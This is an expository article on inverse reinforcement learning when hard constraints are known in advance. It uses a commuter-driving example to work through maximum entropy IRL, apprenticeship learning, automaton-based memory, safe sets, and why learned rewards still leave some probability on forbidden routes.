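# Learning rewards from demonstrations when the constraints are known in advance

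## What inverse reinforcement learning does, and what it means to know the constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function that would explain recorded demonstrations, usually from a human expert. A reward function is a rule that scores what happens in a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes this function and a computer searches for behaviour with a high score. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists helicopter flight, boat sailing and the prediction of taxi routes among IRL's later uses.

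People who collect demonstrations often know some of the rules beforehand, such as that cars may not enter a certain street or that a surgical instrument must stay out of a certain region. Standard IRL receives the demonstrations but not these rules, so it can infer a prohibition only from the absence of the forbidden behaviour in the data.

### A drive to the station

Researchers usually describe a task like driving from home to the railway station every morning as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations the driver can be in, here the stretches of road. Its actions are the choices available in each state, such as turning left or going straight. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. On a dry road, a left turn leads into the street on the left with probability one, but on ice the probability may be lower. The reward function assigns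 a number to each state, or to each state and action together, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there.

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one morning's drive. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from the expert. Most methods assume that the expert follows an optimal or nearly optimal policy for a reward that the observer cannot see. IRL takes the demonstrations and the decision process without its reward, and tries to infer the reward.

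One could also copy the driver directly through behaviour cloning, which fits a function from states to the expert's actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of learning to turn right at a particular intersection. If roadworks block that turn, the copied behaviour is of little use, but a reward that penalises travel time and turns still ranks the remaining routes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add that a cloned policy's small errors can cascade once it strays from the expert's path. The other alternative is to write the reward by hand, which is harder than it looks. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, admitted that although they could drive competently, they could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. *Generalizing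 Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the learned reward to transfer an expert's behaviour to new environments and constraints.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A constant reward, for example, makes every policy optimal (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2023), so it fits any demonstration but is uninformative. Some differences between candidate rewards, such as doubling every value, are harmless. Others change the best policy, but possibly only in states the expert never visited (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Forbidden states are among the states the expert never visited.

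### Matching features

Most of the later work builds on two methods, both of which describe behaviour through features. These are measurements somebody chooses in advance, such as minutes on the road, number of left turns or miles of motorway. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm has to find the weights. A policy's feature expectations are the average totals of these measurements over its trajectories, usually with later steps discounted.

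Abbeel and Ng's method, apprenticeship learning, seeks a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. It goes like this:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

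At the end, the algorithm mixes the policies in its collection, drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory, so that the mixture's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's expected reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies with nearly equal feature expectations therefore have nearly equal expected reward whatever the true weights are, provided the weights are bounded in size. Abbeel and Ng state that the method need not recover the expert's actual reward. It guarantees only that the mixture performs nearly as well as the expert on average.

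Matching leaves a loose end, because many different policies, or mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a principle from statistics: among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no further preferences of its own. When transitions are deterministic, that distribution has a simple form:

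P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z

Here Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Fitting the weights means making the demonstrations as probable as possible, and the gradient for doing so is

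gradient = demonstrated features − the model's expected features

Suppose the driver has two routes to the station, a main road that takes 8 minutes and a ring road that takes 10, and chooses the main road on three mornings out of four. The only feature is travel time in minutes, and the demonstrated average is 8.5. With a weight of zero, the model gives each route a probability of one half and its average is 9 minutes, so the gradient is −0.5 and the weight decreases. It settles at about −0.55 per minute, where the main road is three times as likely as the ring road and the model's average is also 8.5. The fitted reward mildly penalizes driving time, which seems right.

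Real problems have too many trajectories to list, since their number grows exponentially with length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by using a recursion that works backwards from the destination one step at a time. They applied it to GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the model used 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

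When transitions are random, the formula gains a factor:

P(trajectory) ≈ exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z × the transition probabilities along it

This version is an approximation, as Ziebart and colleagues say, and it assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer give a case where it fails. An agent can take a long, certain path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. No policy can improve those odds, but the formula treats the good outcome as one the agent can select for a penalty of log 2, about 0.69. If the discount factor is small enough, it predicts that the agent will favour the shortcut. This error matters for safety because it makes gambles look better than they are. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes it by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices,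 given what the agent knows at each step.

### When the rules are given

There could also be a third route to the station, straight down a pedestrian street. A car could cover it in five minutes, but cars are banned there, and the driver never uses it. Whoever sets up the learning problem knows about the ban before seeing any demonstrations.

Ding and Xue (2022) posed the general version of this problem in *X-MEN*. The designer supplies a set of constraints before learning starts, and every demonstration satisfies them. The algorithm has to infer the reward and learn a policy that also satisfies the constraints on every trajectory. This makes them hard constraints, unlike budget constraints, which cap the expected total of some cost. In the formula, a hard constraint multiplies a trajectory's probability by 1 if the trajectory is permitted and by 0 if it is not, so the partition function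 sums over permitted trajectories only.

That change in the sum can alter the inferred reward a lot. In the station example, excluding the pedestrian street gave a weight of −0.55 per minute. If the street is included, the model has three routes, of 5, 8 and 10 minutes, and the average journey must still be 8.5 minutes, which requires a weight of about +0.22. The same mornings now look like those of a driver who enjoys long journeys, and the fitted model sends the car down the pedestrian street 17% of the time. The example is extreme because minutes are the only feature, but it shows that a missing rule can distort the reward as well as the behaviour.

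Prohibiting a state is different from penalizing it in the reward, as a small example from Liu and colleagues shows. The shortest path passes through a certain state and earns 10, the second shortest avoids that state and earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the state explains this choice, since the shortest path would then earn only 8.5. But if conditions change so that the second path earns 8, an agent with the penalty will go through the state, while an agent with a constraint will still avoid it.

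Ding and Xue identify two problems with using standard IRL when the rules are known. First, they write that standard algorithms eventually find the optimal policy but may need a large number of demonstrations to learn rules that the designer could have stated at the outset. Second, the learned policy may occasionally break a rule even after long training. A method could have either problem without the other. It might learn a rule slowly and then always follow it, or it might come close to the expert after a few demonstrations but continue to break a rule occasionally.

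The paper's experiment supports its complaint about violations much better than its complaint about data. On a nine-by-nine grid with rules about which cells to visit and which to avoid, no more than half of the trajectories from the competing methods were valid, while the paper's algorithm, X-MEN, committed no violations. Extra demonstrations barely changed the competitors' share of valid trajectories, so a shortage of data is probably not the problem. This result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's concession that standard IRL eventually succeeds. The paper's convergence theorem does not settle the matter, because it bounds the error in terms of training iterations, not the number of demonstrations.

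Violations can also be far rarer than that. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one author drove for two minutes in a "nice" style whose first priority was to avoid collisions. The collision feature was 0.0000 for the demonstration and 0.0001 for the learned policy, or roughly one colliding frame in ten thousand. The demonstration had only 1,200 frames, so a single colliding frame would have registered as 0.0008. The learned policy matches the demonstration's collision feature very closely, and Abbeel and Ng did not try to enforce a hard constraint, but it would still break a rule against hitting other cars about once every quarter of an hour.

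A neighbouring line of research, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, usually takes the reward as given and infers the constraints. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a generic model, such as a car that can reach 500 km/h, and look for the added constraints, such as a 100 km/h speed limit, that make the demonstrations most probable. The reward is fixed because of the ambiguity described earlier. A detour can mean that the expert dislikes the direct route or that the direct route is forbidden, and demonstrations alone may not separate the two. Recent work still makes this assumption. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, treat rewards as observable. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints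 Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do the same in their main setting. They generate imaginary trajectories that would have earned more reward than the expert's and treat them as evidence of what the expert was not allowed to do. Ding and Xue's problem resolves the same ambiguity by fixing the constraints and learning the reward.

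## Writing down the constraints in a form the learner can use

Before learning starts, the designer has to turn a rule such as "no cars in the pedestrian street" into a test that a program can run on a trajectory. Most constraints a designer is likely to know in advance can be written in one of four forms. The forms differ in how much of the trajectory the test needs and in whether occasional violations are acceptable.

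| Form | Example from the drive to the station | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state constraint | Never enter the pedestrian street | Every trajectory in which each step passes the test on its own |
| Trajectory constraint | Stop at the school before going to the station | Every trajectory that passes the test as a whole |
| Probability bound | Leave the road on at most one drive in 10,000 | Rare violations, however long each one lasts |
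| Budget constraint | Spend at most two minutes per drive in bus lanes, on average | Violations on any drive, if the average total stays within the limit |

Trajectory constraints are the most varied. Ding and Xue tested X-MEN on a grid where the agent had to visit one marked cell before any of the others. They also used the recorded paths of ten volunteers who had to walk through one choke point and could not take the same action more than three times in a row. In another example, at least half of the cells on a path must lie in a shaded area.

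Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give formulas for the two forms that tolerate violations. In both, the designer chooses the limit ξ:

probability bound: P(the trajectory ever enters an unsafe state) ≤ ξ

budget constraint: E[total cost of the trajectory] ≤ ξ

If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, with no discounting, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so a budget of 0.01 also keeps the probability of a violation at or below 1%. But a policy can meet the 1% limit and still exceed the budget. For example, a policy that enters the pedestrian street on one drive in 100 and stays there for 50 steps has an expected cost of 0.5. Wachi and colleagues note that problems with probability bounds are hard to solve directly,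 so some researchers use the stricter budget instead.

A budget constraint becomes a hard constraint when the limit is zero and costs are never negative, because any violation with a chance of happening would push the average cost above zero. Budgets in experiments are often far from zero. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) used an expected cost limit of 25 in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. A budget like that can allow some violations, so it does not express a designer's rule that something must never happen.

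### Adding memory to the state

A program can enforce a single-state constraint by deleting the forbidden actions from the decision process. This does not work for a trajectory constraint, because the same action in the same state may be legal on one trajectory and illegal on another. The usual remedy is to add to the state whatever history is needed to check the constraint.

A finite automaton tracks what has happened so far, using a fixed number of memory states and a table that gives the next memory state after each step. Pairing every state of the task with every memory state produces a new decision process, called the product. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the product's set of states as S × Q, where S is the set of task states and Q is the set of memory states. Designers often write the rules in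 temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "until", and software translates the rules into automata.

*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) gives the example of a four-by-four grid on which the agent may not move right twice in a row. Two memory states are enough, R if the last move was to the right and N if it was not. In the cell just to the right of the start, an agent that came straight from the start is in state (cell, R) and may not move right again, while an agent that arrived from a neighbouring row is in (cell, N) and may. In the product of grid and memory, the rule becomes "no right move from a state marked R", which is a single-state constraint. The product has 32 states instead of the grid's 16, but four of them never occur because no move to the right ends in the leftmost column.

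The size of the product depends on how much the rule requires the program to remember:

- For "never the same action more than three times in a row", the memory holds the last action and the length of the current run. That takes 7 memory states with two actions and 13 with four, including one for the start.
- Visiting k places in a fixed order takes k + 1 memory states. Visiting them in any order takes 2^k, which is 1,024 for ten places.
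- For "at least half the path in the shaded area", the memory holds the difference between shaded and unshaded cells so far. On a path of up to 20 steps this can be anything from −20 to 20, so there are 41 memory states, and longer paths need more.
- A deadline requires the remaining time.

Combining rules can multiply the number of memory states needed. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that, if it steps in water, must dry off before recharging. Tracking this rule takes two bits of memory, or four states. Adding the limit on repeated actions in four directions, which takes 13 states, brings the total to as many as 4 × 13 = 52 memory states for every cell. Storing the robot's whole history would avoid the need to design an automaton, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that the number of states then grows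 exponentially. With three actions, there are about 3.5 billion possible histories after only 20 steps.

The product is small for Ding and Xue's nine-by-nine grid. The agent had to visit a cell marked with a triangle first, and also exactly one square and one circle. One memory state covers the time before the triangle, and four cover the time after it, when the agent has visited the square, the circle, both or neither. The 81 cells therefore become at most 405 states, which the backward recursion of Ziebart and colleagues could handle easily. Ding and Xue argue that dynamic programming of this kind cannot work well under such constraints, which is right for the original 81 cells but not for the product.

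Giving the learner memory makes a rule easier to learn but does not enforce it. Quint and colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning algorithm the state of an automaton as an extra input on twelve Safety Gym tasks. The automaton tracked how close the robot was to a hazard. The algorithm committed fewer violations with this input than without it on nine tasks, and more on the other three.

### Permitted states that lead to forbidden ones

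A list of forbidden states can leave out states that make a violation certain. For example, a rule against collisions permits a car to be 15 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with no room to swerve, because it has not hit anything yet. But if its brakes can slow it by at most 10 m/s each second, it will hit the wall within one second, at 10 m/s or faster, whatever the driver does.

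Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a car like this as an example. At that deceleration, stopping from speed v takes v²/20 metres, so the car is safe only if the wall is at least that far away, which means 20 metres at 20 m/s. The safe set consists of all the states from which some policy can keep the constraints for ever. One can compute it backwards:

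1. Start with the set of forbidden states.
2. Add every state in which each available action could lead into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing more. The states still outside form the safe set.

Yang and colleagues use time steps of 0.1 seconds, so the first round adds the cars that will hit the wall on the next step, and the tenth round adds the car at 15 metres and 20 m/s.

The term "backward reachable tube" is easy to misread because papers use it in opposite senses. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, use it for the states from which failure is inevitable. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses it for the safe states.

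The extra work is unnecessary for a perfect planner. Qadri and colleagues prove that the best policies that avoid the forbidden states are also the best policies that avoid every doomed state, since entering one means breaking the rule later. The extra work is also unnecessary for a formula that gives probability zero to whole trajectories. The safe set matters when a program checks only the next few steps. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a planner with a short look-ahead crashed even from some starting states inside the safe set, because it braked too late. With a ten-step look-ahead, it avoided crashing from nearly all of them.

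Training under a constraint does not reliably solve this problem either. In a similar braking task from *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), three reinforcement-learning algorithms designed for constraints (PPO-Lag, P3O and CUP) each failed to stop in time from at least one starting state.

Once the safe set is known, the rule becomes a single-state constraint. In each state, the car may take only actions that keep it inside the set. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) applies this to a car following another. If both can brake at 10 m/s², and the follower drives at 30 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s, the follower needs 45 metres to stop and the leader 20, so the gap must exceed 25 metres, plus a margin. This condition gives a lower and an upper limit on the follower's acceleration in every state.

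Trajectory constraints create doomed states too. On Ding and Xue's grid, the agent can move only up, right or diagonally up and right. If it passes the triangle without visiting it, it can never go back, so it is doomed even though it has not entered a forbidden cell. The backward computation therefore has to run on the product, after the memory is added.

The safe set also depends on the vehicle and the driver, even when the forbidden states stay the same. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026), braking strength is known only to within a range. If that range were 5 to 10 m/s², a cautious designer would have to assume 5, and the required distance at 20 m/s would double to 40 metres. Human drivers also need time to react, so the UK stopping distances in Irwin Mitchell's *Road Traffic Offence Information* include 9 metres for thinking as well as 14 for braking at 30 mph. According to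 the road-safety charity Brake, the thinking distance is based on a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, while the Transport Research Laboratory put the average at 1.5 seconds, which adds 11 metres. Compared with the person who gave the demonstrations, a computer that reacts faster has a larger safe set and a robot with weaker brakes has a smaller one.

Exact computation is feasible only for small problems. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for distance and speed, but a trillion for six variables. Yang and colleagues report that neural-network approximations scale better but often lack formal guarantees. A designer can instead use a simpler, more cautious set, though this somewhat reduces performance. When Yang and colleagues required a distance of 0.5v² instead of 0.05v² (200 metres instead of 20 at 20 m/s), the car started braking immediately in situations where it could have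 waited. An overcautious set can also make good demonstrations appear to violate the constraints.

### Checking the demonstrations and the rules

Once the constraints are written down, two checks are worth running before learning starts. The first is whether the demonstrations obey the constraints. This takes little computation, since it only requires running each demonstration through the automaton and looking for forbidden or unsafe states.

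Skipping this check can ruin the learned reward. Suppose the driver took the forbidden five-minute pedestrian street on one of four recorded mornings and the eight-minute main road on the other three. The demonstrated average is 7.25 minutes, but no mixture of the permitted routes averages less than 8. The gradient stays negative however far the weight on travel time falls, so training never converges. Ding and Xue's loss function would not reveal the problem. It omits the term that tests the constraints, because that term does not depend on the weights.

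A demonstration can fail a check even when the demonstrator did nothing wrong. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) translates German rules for dual carriageways into logic and compares them with recorded traffic. Drivers broke the formal rules to varying degrees, and the comparison helped define the terms in the rules more precisely. Similarly, if a recorded car leaves the computed safe set and nothing bad happens, the assumed braking strength may be too low, or the driver may have been lucky.

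When a demonstration breaks a constraint, the right response depends on the cause. If the rule is wrong, the designer should correct it. If people break it routinely and nobody minds, a budget describes it better than a hard constraint. If the demonstrator was careless, removing the demonstration is reasonable. But Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, argue against discarding demonstrations in which a driver breaks an acceleration limit by braking hard for a pedestrian. Those recordings show what an expert does in an emergency, and there may be few of them.

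The other check is whether the constraints contradict one another, as "visit the school first" and "visit the bakery first" do. To find less obvious conflicts, one can build the product with all the rules together and compute its safe set. If a starting state lies outside that set, no policy can guarantee all the rules from there. When transitions are random, it also helps to know the highest probability with which the rules can be satisfied. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) reduces this to a standard calculation, since the highest probability of satisfying a temporal-logic rule equals the highest probability of reaching a particular set of product states. If that probability is 0.97, the designer has to change the rules or accept a probability bound.

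Some constraints conflict only in emergencies. Andrews and colleagues built a toy example in which a neural network imitates 1,000 simulated drives around a track, where a pedestrian sometimes steps onto a crosswalk. One constraint caps total acceleration, including braking, at 2.5. The other requires braking of at least v²/(2d), where v is the car's speed and d is the free distance to the pedestrian. The two conflict whenever the pedestrian appears less than v²/5 away.

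Andrews and colleagues rank the constraints to decide which takes priority when they conflict. Training penalizes violations of both, but the weight of the acceleration penalty shrinks relative to that of the pedestrian penalty. For convex problems in which the pedestrian constraint is achievable on its own, they prove, under some technical conditions, that the result keeps the pedestrian constraint exactly, exceeds the acceleration limit as little as possible, and imitates the expert as closely as it can within those bounds. If the constraints are compatible, the method satisfies both.

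The simulated expert did not always brake hard enough and had a collision rate of 18%. The learned policy had no collisions in 2,000 test drives with ranked constraints, a 14% collision rate with equally weighted constraints, and a 31% rate with the acceleration limit alone. The acceleration limit alone made the policy more dangerous than the expert because the cap of 2.5 ruled out the harder half of the expert's emergency braking, which ranged from 2 to 3.

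The experiment covers one toy task, and its neural network does not meet the theorem's convexity condition. The policy also copies actions directly instead of learning a reward, so the experiment does not show how well ranking would work in IRL. A designer using IRL could get a similar effect by writing the exception into the rule, so that acceleration must stay below 2.5 unless a pedestrian makes harder braking necessary. Demonstrations of successful emergency stops would then satisfy the constraints. Demonstrations in which the expert braked too gently would still break them, and a method that gives forbidden trajectories probability zero would have to leave those demonstrations out.

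## Why standard methods leave forbidden behaviour possible

Suppose the demonstrations have passed both checks, and the designer runs standard IRL on them without supplying the constraints. In the station example, leaving out the pedestrian street led IRL to infer a preference for long journeys instead of a dislike of them. An example with rounder numbers shows what causes this error and what happens when the designer tries to fix it with more data, a better feature or a different algorithm.

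### Three routes, one of them forbidden

Routes A, B and C lead to the same place and are 2, 4 and 6 kilometres long. Route A is forbidden, and the expert takes B on 80% of drives and C on the other 20%. The only feature is length, and the reward is −w × length, so a positive w favours shorter routes. The expert's mean length is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 kilometres.

Maximum entropy IRL looks for the w at which the model's mean length is also 4.4. Let x = exp(−2w), the factor by which two extra kilometres change a route's probability. The probabilities of A, B and C are then in the ratio 1 : x : x², and the condition is

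(2 + 4x + 6x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 4.4

This simplifies to x² − 0.25x − 1.5 = 0. The positive solution is x ≈ 1.356, which gives w ≈ −0.152. So the fitted reward favours longer routes, and the model still takes the forbidden one on 24% of drives. Those short drives lower the mean, so the model has to take C often to bring it back up to 4.4.

With A excluded, only B and C remain, and the mean is 4.4 when B is four times as likely as C. That requires exp(2w) = 4, or w ≈ 0.693, so each extra kilometre now halves a route's probability.

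| | w | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Fitted with A available | −0.152 | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Fitted with A excluded | 0.693 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Fitted with A excluded, then run with A available | 0.693 | 76% | 19% | 5% |

In the last row, the designer excludes A while fitting the reward but lets the finished policy choose among all three routes. The result is worse than leaving the rule out entirely, because the reward now correctly favours short routes and A is the shortest. The rule has to apply both during learning and when the policy runs.

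More demonstrations would not help, because the figures of 80%, 20% and 4.4 are already exact, as if the designer had recorded infinitely many drives, and the likelihood has a single peak at w ≈ −0.152. But many different behaviours have a mean of 4.4. If A has probability a, B has 0.8 − 2a and C has 0.2 + a, the mean is 4.4 for every a between 0 and 0.4. Maximum entropy IRL picks the most spread-out of these distributions, at a ≈ 0.24. This is a sensible default among permitted paths, but it gives probability to a forbidden path unless something in the features counts against it.

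The demonstrations contain evidence of the ban. The geometric mean probability of the recorded drives is 61% under the model that excludes A, compared with 34% under the model that includes it. But w can only make the model favour shorter or longer routes, so no value of w can remove A while keeping B more likely than C.

### Adding a feature for the forbidden route

One fix is to add a feature that equals 1 on route A and 0 elsewhere, with its own weight v. The expert never takes A, so the feature's average in the demonstrations is zero, and to match it the model must give A zero probability. That happens only in the limit as v goes to minus infinity, where w returns to 0.693 and the model is identical to the one that excludes A.

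Training approaches the limit slowly. The arithmetic is simpler if w stays at 0.693 and only v changes. The gradient for v is the demonstrated average minus the model's, which is 0 − P(A), so the steps shrink as violations become rarer. With a step size of 1 and P(A) already small, each step multiplies P(A) by about 1 − P(A), which adds about 1 to 1/P(A). After t steps, P(A) is therefore roughly 1/t, or about 1% after 100 steps, 0.1% after 1,000 and one drive in a million after a million. Larger steps speed this up, but v remains finite, so P(A) stays above zero. This may partly explain Ding and Xue's complaint that standard IRL can still break rules occasionally after many rounds of training.

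Regularization stops the forbidden route's probability from falling to zero. Designers often subtract a penalty on large weights from the training objective to keep the model from fitting noise in the data. If they subtract an L2 penalty of ½ × 0.01 × v² from the average log-likelihood, the weight settles where P(A) = 0.01 × |v|, at v ≈ −4.27, and the model takes the forbidden route on 4.3% of drives however long training lasts. If they subtract the same penalty from the total log-likelihood of 100 drives instead, the figure falls to about 0.08%.

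With an L1 penalty, which is proportional to |v|, P(A) ends up exactly equal to the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.01 leaves violations on 1% of drives. Ziebart and colleagues explain the penalty as a way to account for the uncertainty of averages from a limited sample. Allowing the model's averages to differ from the sample's by up to a margin is mathematically the same as adding an L1 penalty. This margin is harmless for most features, but for a feature that marks a violation, it is a permitted violation rate, and the maximum entropy model commits violations at exactly that rate.

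### Separate causes of violation

The example contains several faults that a designer would have to repair in different ways.

The first fit failed because its features could not express the rule. Scobee and Sastry consider most IRL methods "ill suited" to hard constraints because those methods assume a reward function can represent the whole task. A designer can often add the missing feature, as with the marker for route A. Adding one is harder when the rule is about order, such as visiting the school before the station, because visit counts are the same in either order unless the state includes an automaton's memory of earlier visits.

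Even with the right feature, a finite reward never makes a trajectory impossible, because exp(reward) is always positive. In the form of maximum entropy IRL that Liu and colleagues describe, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, so every action with a finite value also has some chance of being chosen. Small chances add up over a long trajectory. Suppose a drive passes 20 junctions, each with two permitted turnings and one forbidden one, with equal rewards except for a penalty of 4.27 on the forbidden turning. The driver takes the forbidden turning only 0.7% of the time at any one junction, but does so at least once in 13% of drives.

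Regularization and early stopping keep the penalty smaller than the data would otherwise make it, which helps when the demonstrations happen to omit permitted behaviour. If the expert takes C on 20% of drives, there is a 33% chance that five recorded drives contain only B. Without regularization, a model with a separate weight for each route would then drive the probability of C towards zero, although C is permitted. A general penalty on weights prevents this, but it also keeps the model from driving the probability of A, the forbidden route, towards zero.

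The remaining cause is that different sets of trajectories can produce the same averages. Suppose the rule is to stop at exactly one of two bakeries on the same road, and the expert chooses each on half of the days. A policy that depends only on the car's position cannot act differently at the second bakery based on whether the car stopped at the first. If it matches the expert's frequencies perfectly, it stops at each bakery independently with probability one half. It therefore stops at both on a quarter of drives and at neither on another quarter, breaking the rule half the time even though every average is correct. Adding a feature that is positive when a trajectory breaks the rule and zero otherwise avoids this problem, because its average can be zero only if no trajectory breaks the rule.

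The competing methods' lack of memory and reliance on matching averages could also explain why extra demonstrations barely helped them on Ding and Xue's grid, since more data fixes neither fault.

### Why an unvisited state is ambiguous

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) divide the states that an expert never visits into those that are forbidden and those that are permitted but earn little reward. A learner therefore can't conclude that a state is forbidden just because the expert never goes there. IRL does not distinguish between the two groups, and Baert and colleagues warn that this can lead to violations when the agent ends up in states that the expert never visited.

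Suppose the example also has a permitted route D, 12 kilometres long. An expert who halves the probability of a route for each extra kilometre would take D on about 0.3% of drives, so D will probably be missing from a few dozen demonstrations, just as A is. A model with a separate weight for each route and no feature for length cannot distinguish A from D. Training gives both the same small probability if it is regularized, and pushes both towards zero if it is not.

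A known reward can separate the two. Scobee and Sastry measure how much more probable the demonstrations become when a route is excluded. If the reward has w = 0.693, an unconstrained expert should take A on 76% of drives, so excluding A makes each demonstration about 4.2 times as probable. Excluding D as well raises that probability by a further factor of only about 1.003. A route's absence is strong evidence of a ban only if an unconstrained expert would be expected to use it.

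*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding condition for an exactly optimal expert. If an action the expert avoids would earn more reward than the expert's own choice, it must break a constraint, since otherwise the expert could have done better. If it would earn the same or less, the expert had no reason to take it, so no constraint is needed to explain its absence. This test requires a known reward, which a designer using IRL does not have.

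Demonstrators may also avoid a state because it makes a later violation inevitable, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop. Qadri and colleagues show that constraint-learning methods rule out these states as well as the forbidden ones. A constraint learned from a lorry's demonstrations could therefore rule out behaviour that is safe for a car with better brakes.

Forbidding everything the expert did not visit would remove the risk of going to a forbidden place. Liu and colleagues call this a trivial solution, and Yue and colleagues note that it sacrifices performance. In the three-route example, it would ban C whenever the sample happened to contain only B, and if B then closed, the learner would have no route. A designer with a list of prohibitions does not have to choose between banning every unvisited place and risking a visit to a forbidden one.

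### Apprenticeship learning and adversarial imitation

Apprenticeship learning also matches averages, though without the exponential formula. Suppose Abbeel and Ng's algorithm runs on the three routes with length as the only feature and starts with a policy that always takes A. The expert's mean is longer than 2, so the best weight rewards length, and the next policy always takes C. Mixing the two policies, with probability 0.4 for A and 0.6 for C, matches the expert's mean of 4.4 exactly, so the algorithm stops. The resulting policy breaks the rule on 40% of drives, the highest rate compatible with the mean, and never takes the expert's favourite route. Starting from C gives the same mixture. Starting from B reproduces the expert's behaviour by luck, with B on 80% of drives and C on 20%.

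The marker for route A helps more here than it does in maximum entropy IRL. Starting from A again, the algorithm adds C as before, but no mixture of A and C now matches both features. The next set of weights penalizes A, and the algorithm adds B. It can then match the expert exactly with 80% B and 20% C, and give A a probability of zero. Each policy in the mixture takes one route every time, so leaving out the policy that takes A removes that route entirely. However, with lengths in kilometres and a tolerance ε of 0.4, the algorithm would have stopped before adding B, and its mixture would have taken A on 38% of drives.

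Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee does not cover a rule that the features miss. They assume that rewards are at most 1 in size and show that if the features fail to capture part of the true reward, the learned policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest missing amount. A hard constraint amounts to an unlimited penalty, so their result does not limit the shortfall when a constraint is missing. They also suggest that a person could inspect the policies in the collection and pick an acceptable one. In the length-only example, a designer who rejected A would be left with C, the longest route.

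Adversarial imitation replaces chosen features with a trained classifier. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the classifier learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy receives reward for pairs the classifier labels as the expert's. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes IRL in general as a game of this form, in which one player chooses a reward and the other chooses a policy.

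If the classifier can recognize route A, then with unlimited data and perfect training the policy never takes it. But training in effect minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a statistical distance between the expert's behaviour and the policy's, and removing the last few violations barely reduces it. If a policy copies the expert on 99% of drives and takes A on the other 1%, the distance is already only about 0.5% of its maximum. The classifier also usually compares single steps, so it may be unable to tell the expert from a policy that breaks the bakery rule half the time.

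| Cause of violation | Maximum entropy IRL | Apprenticeship learning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features cannot express the rule | Yes | Yes | Only if the classifier's inputs omit something the rule depends on |
| Finite rewards leave some probability | Yes | No, because its policies can avoid an action completely | Yes, if the policy gives every action some probability |
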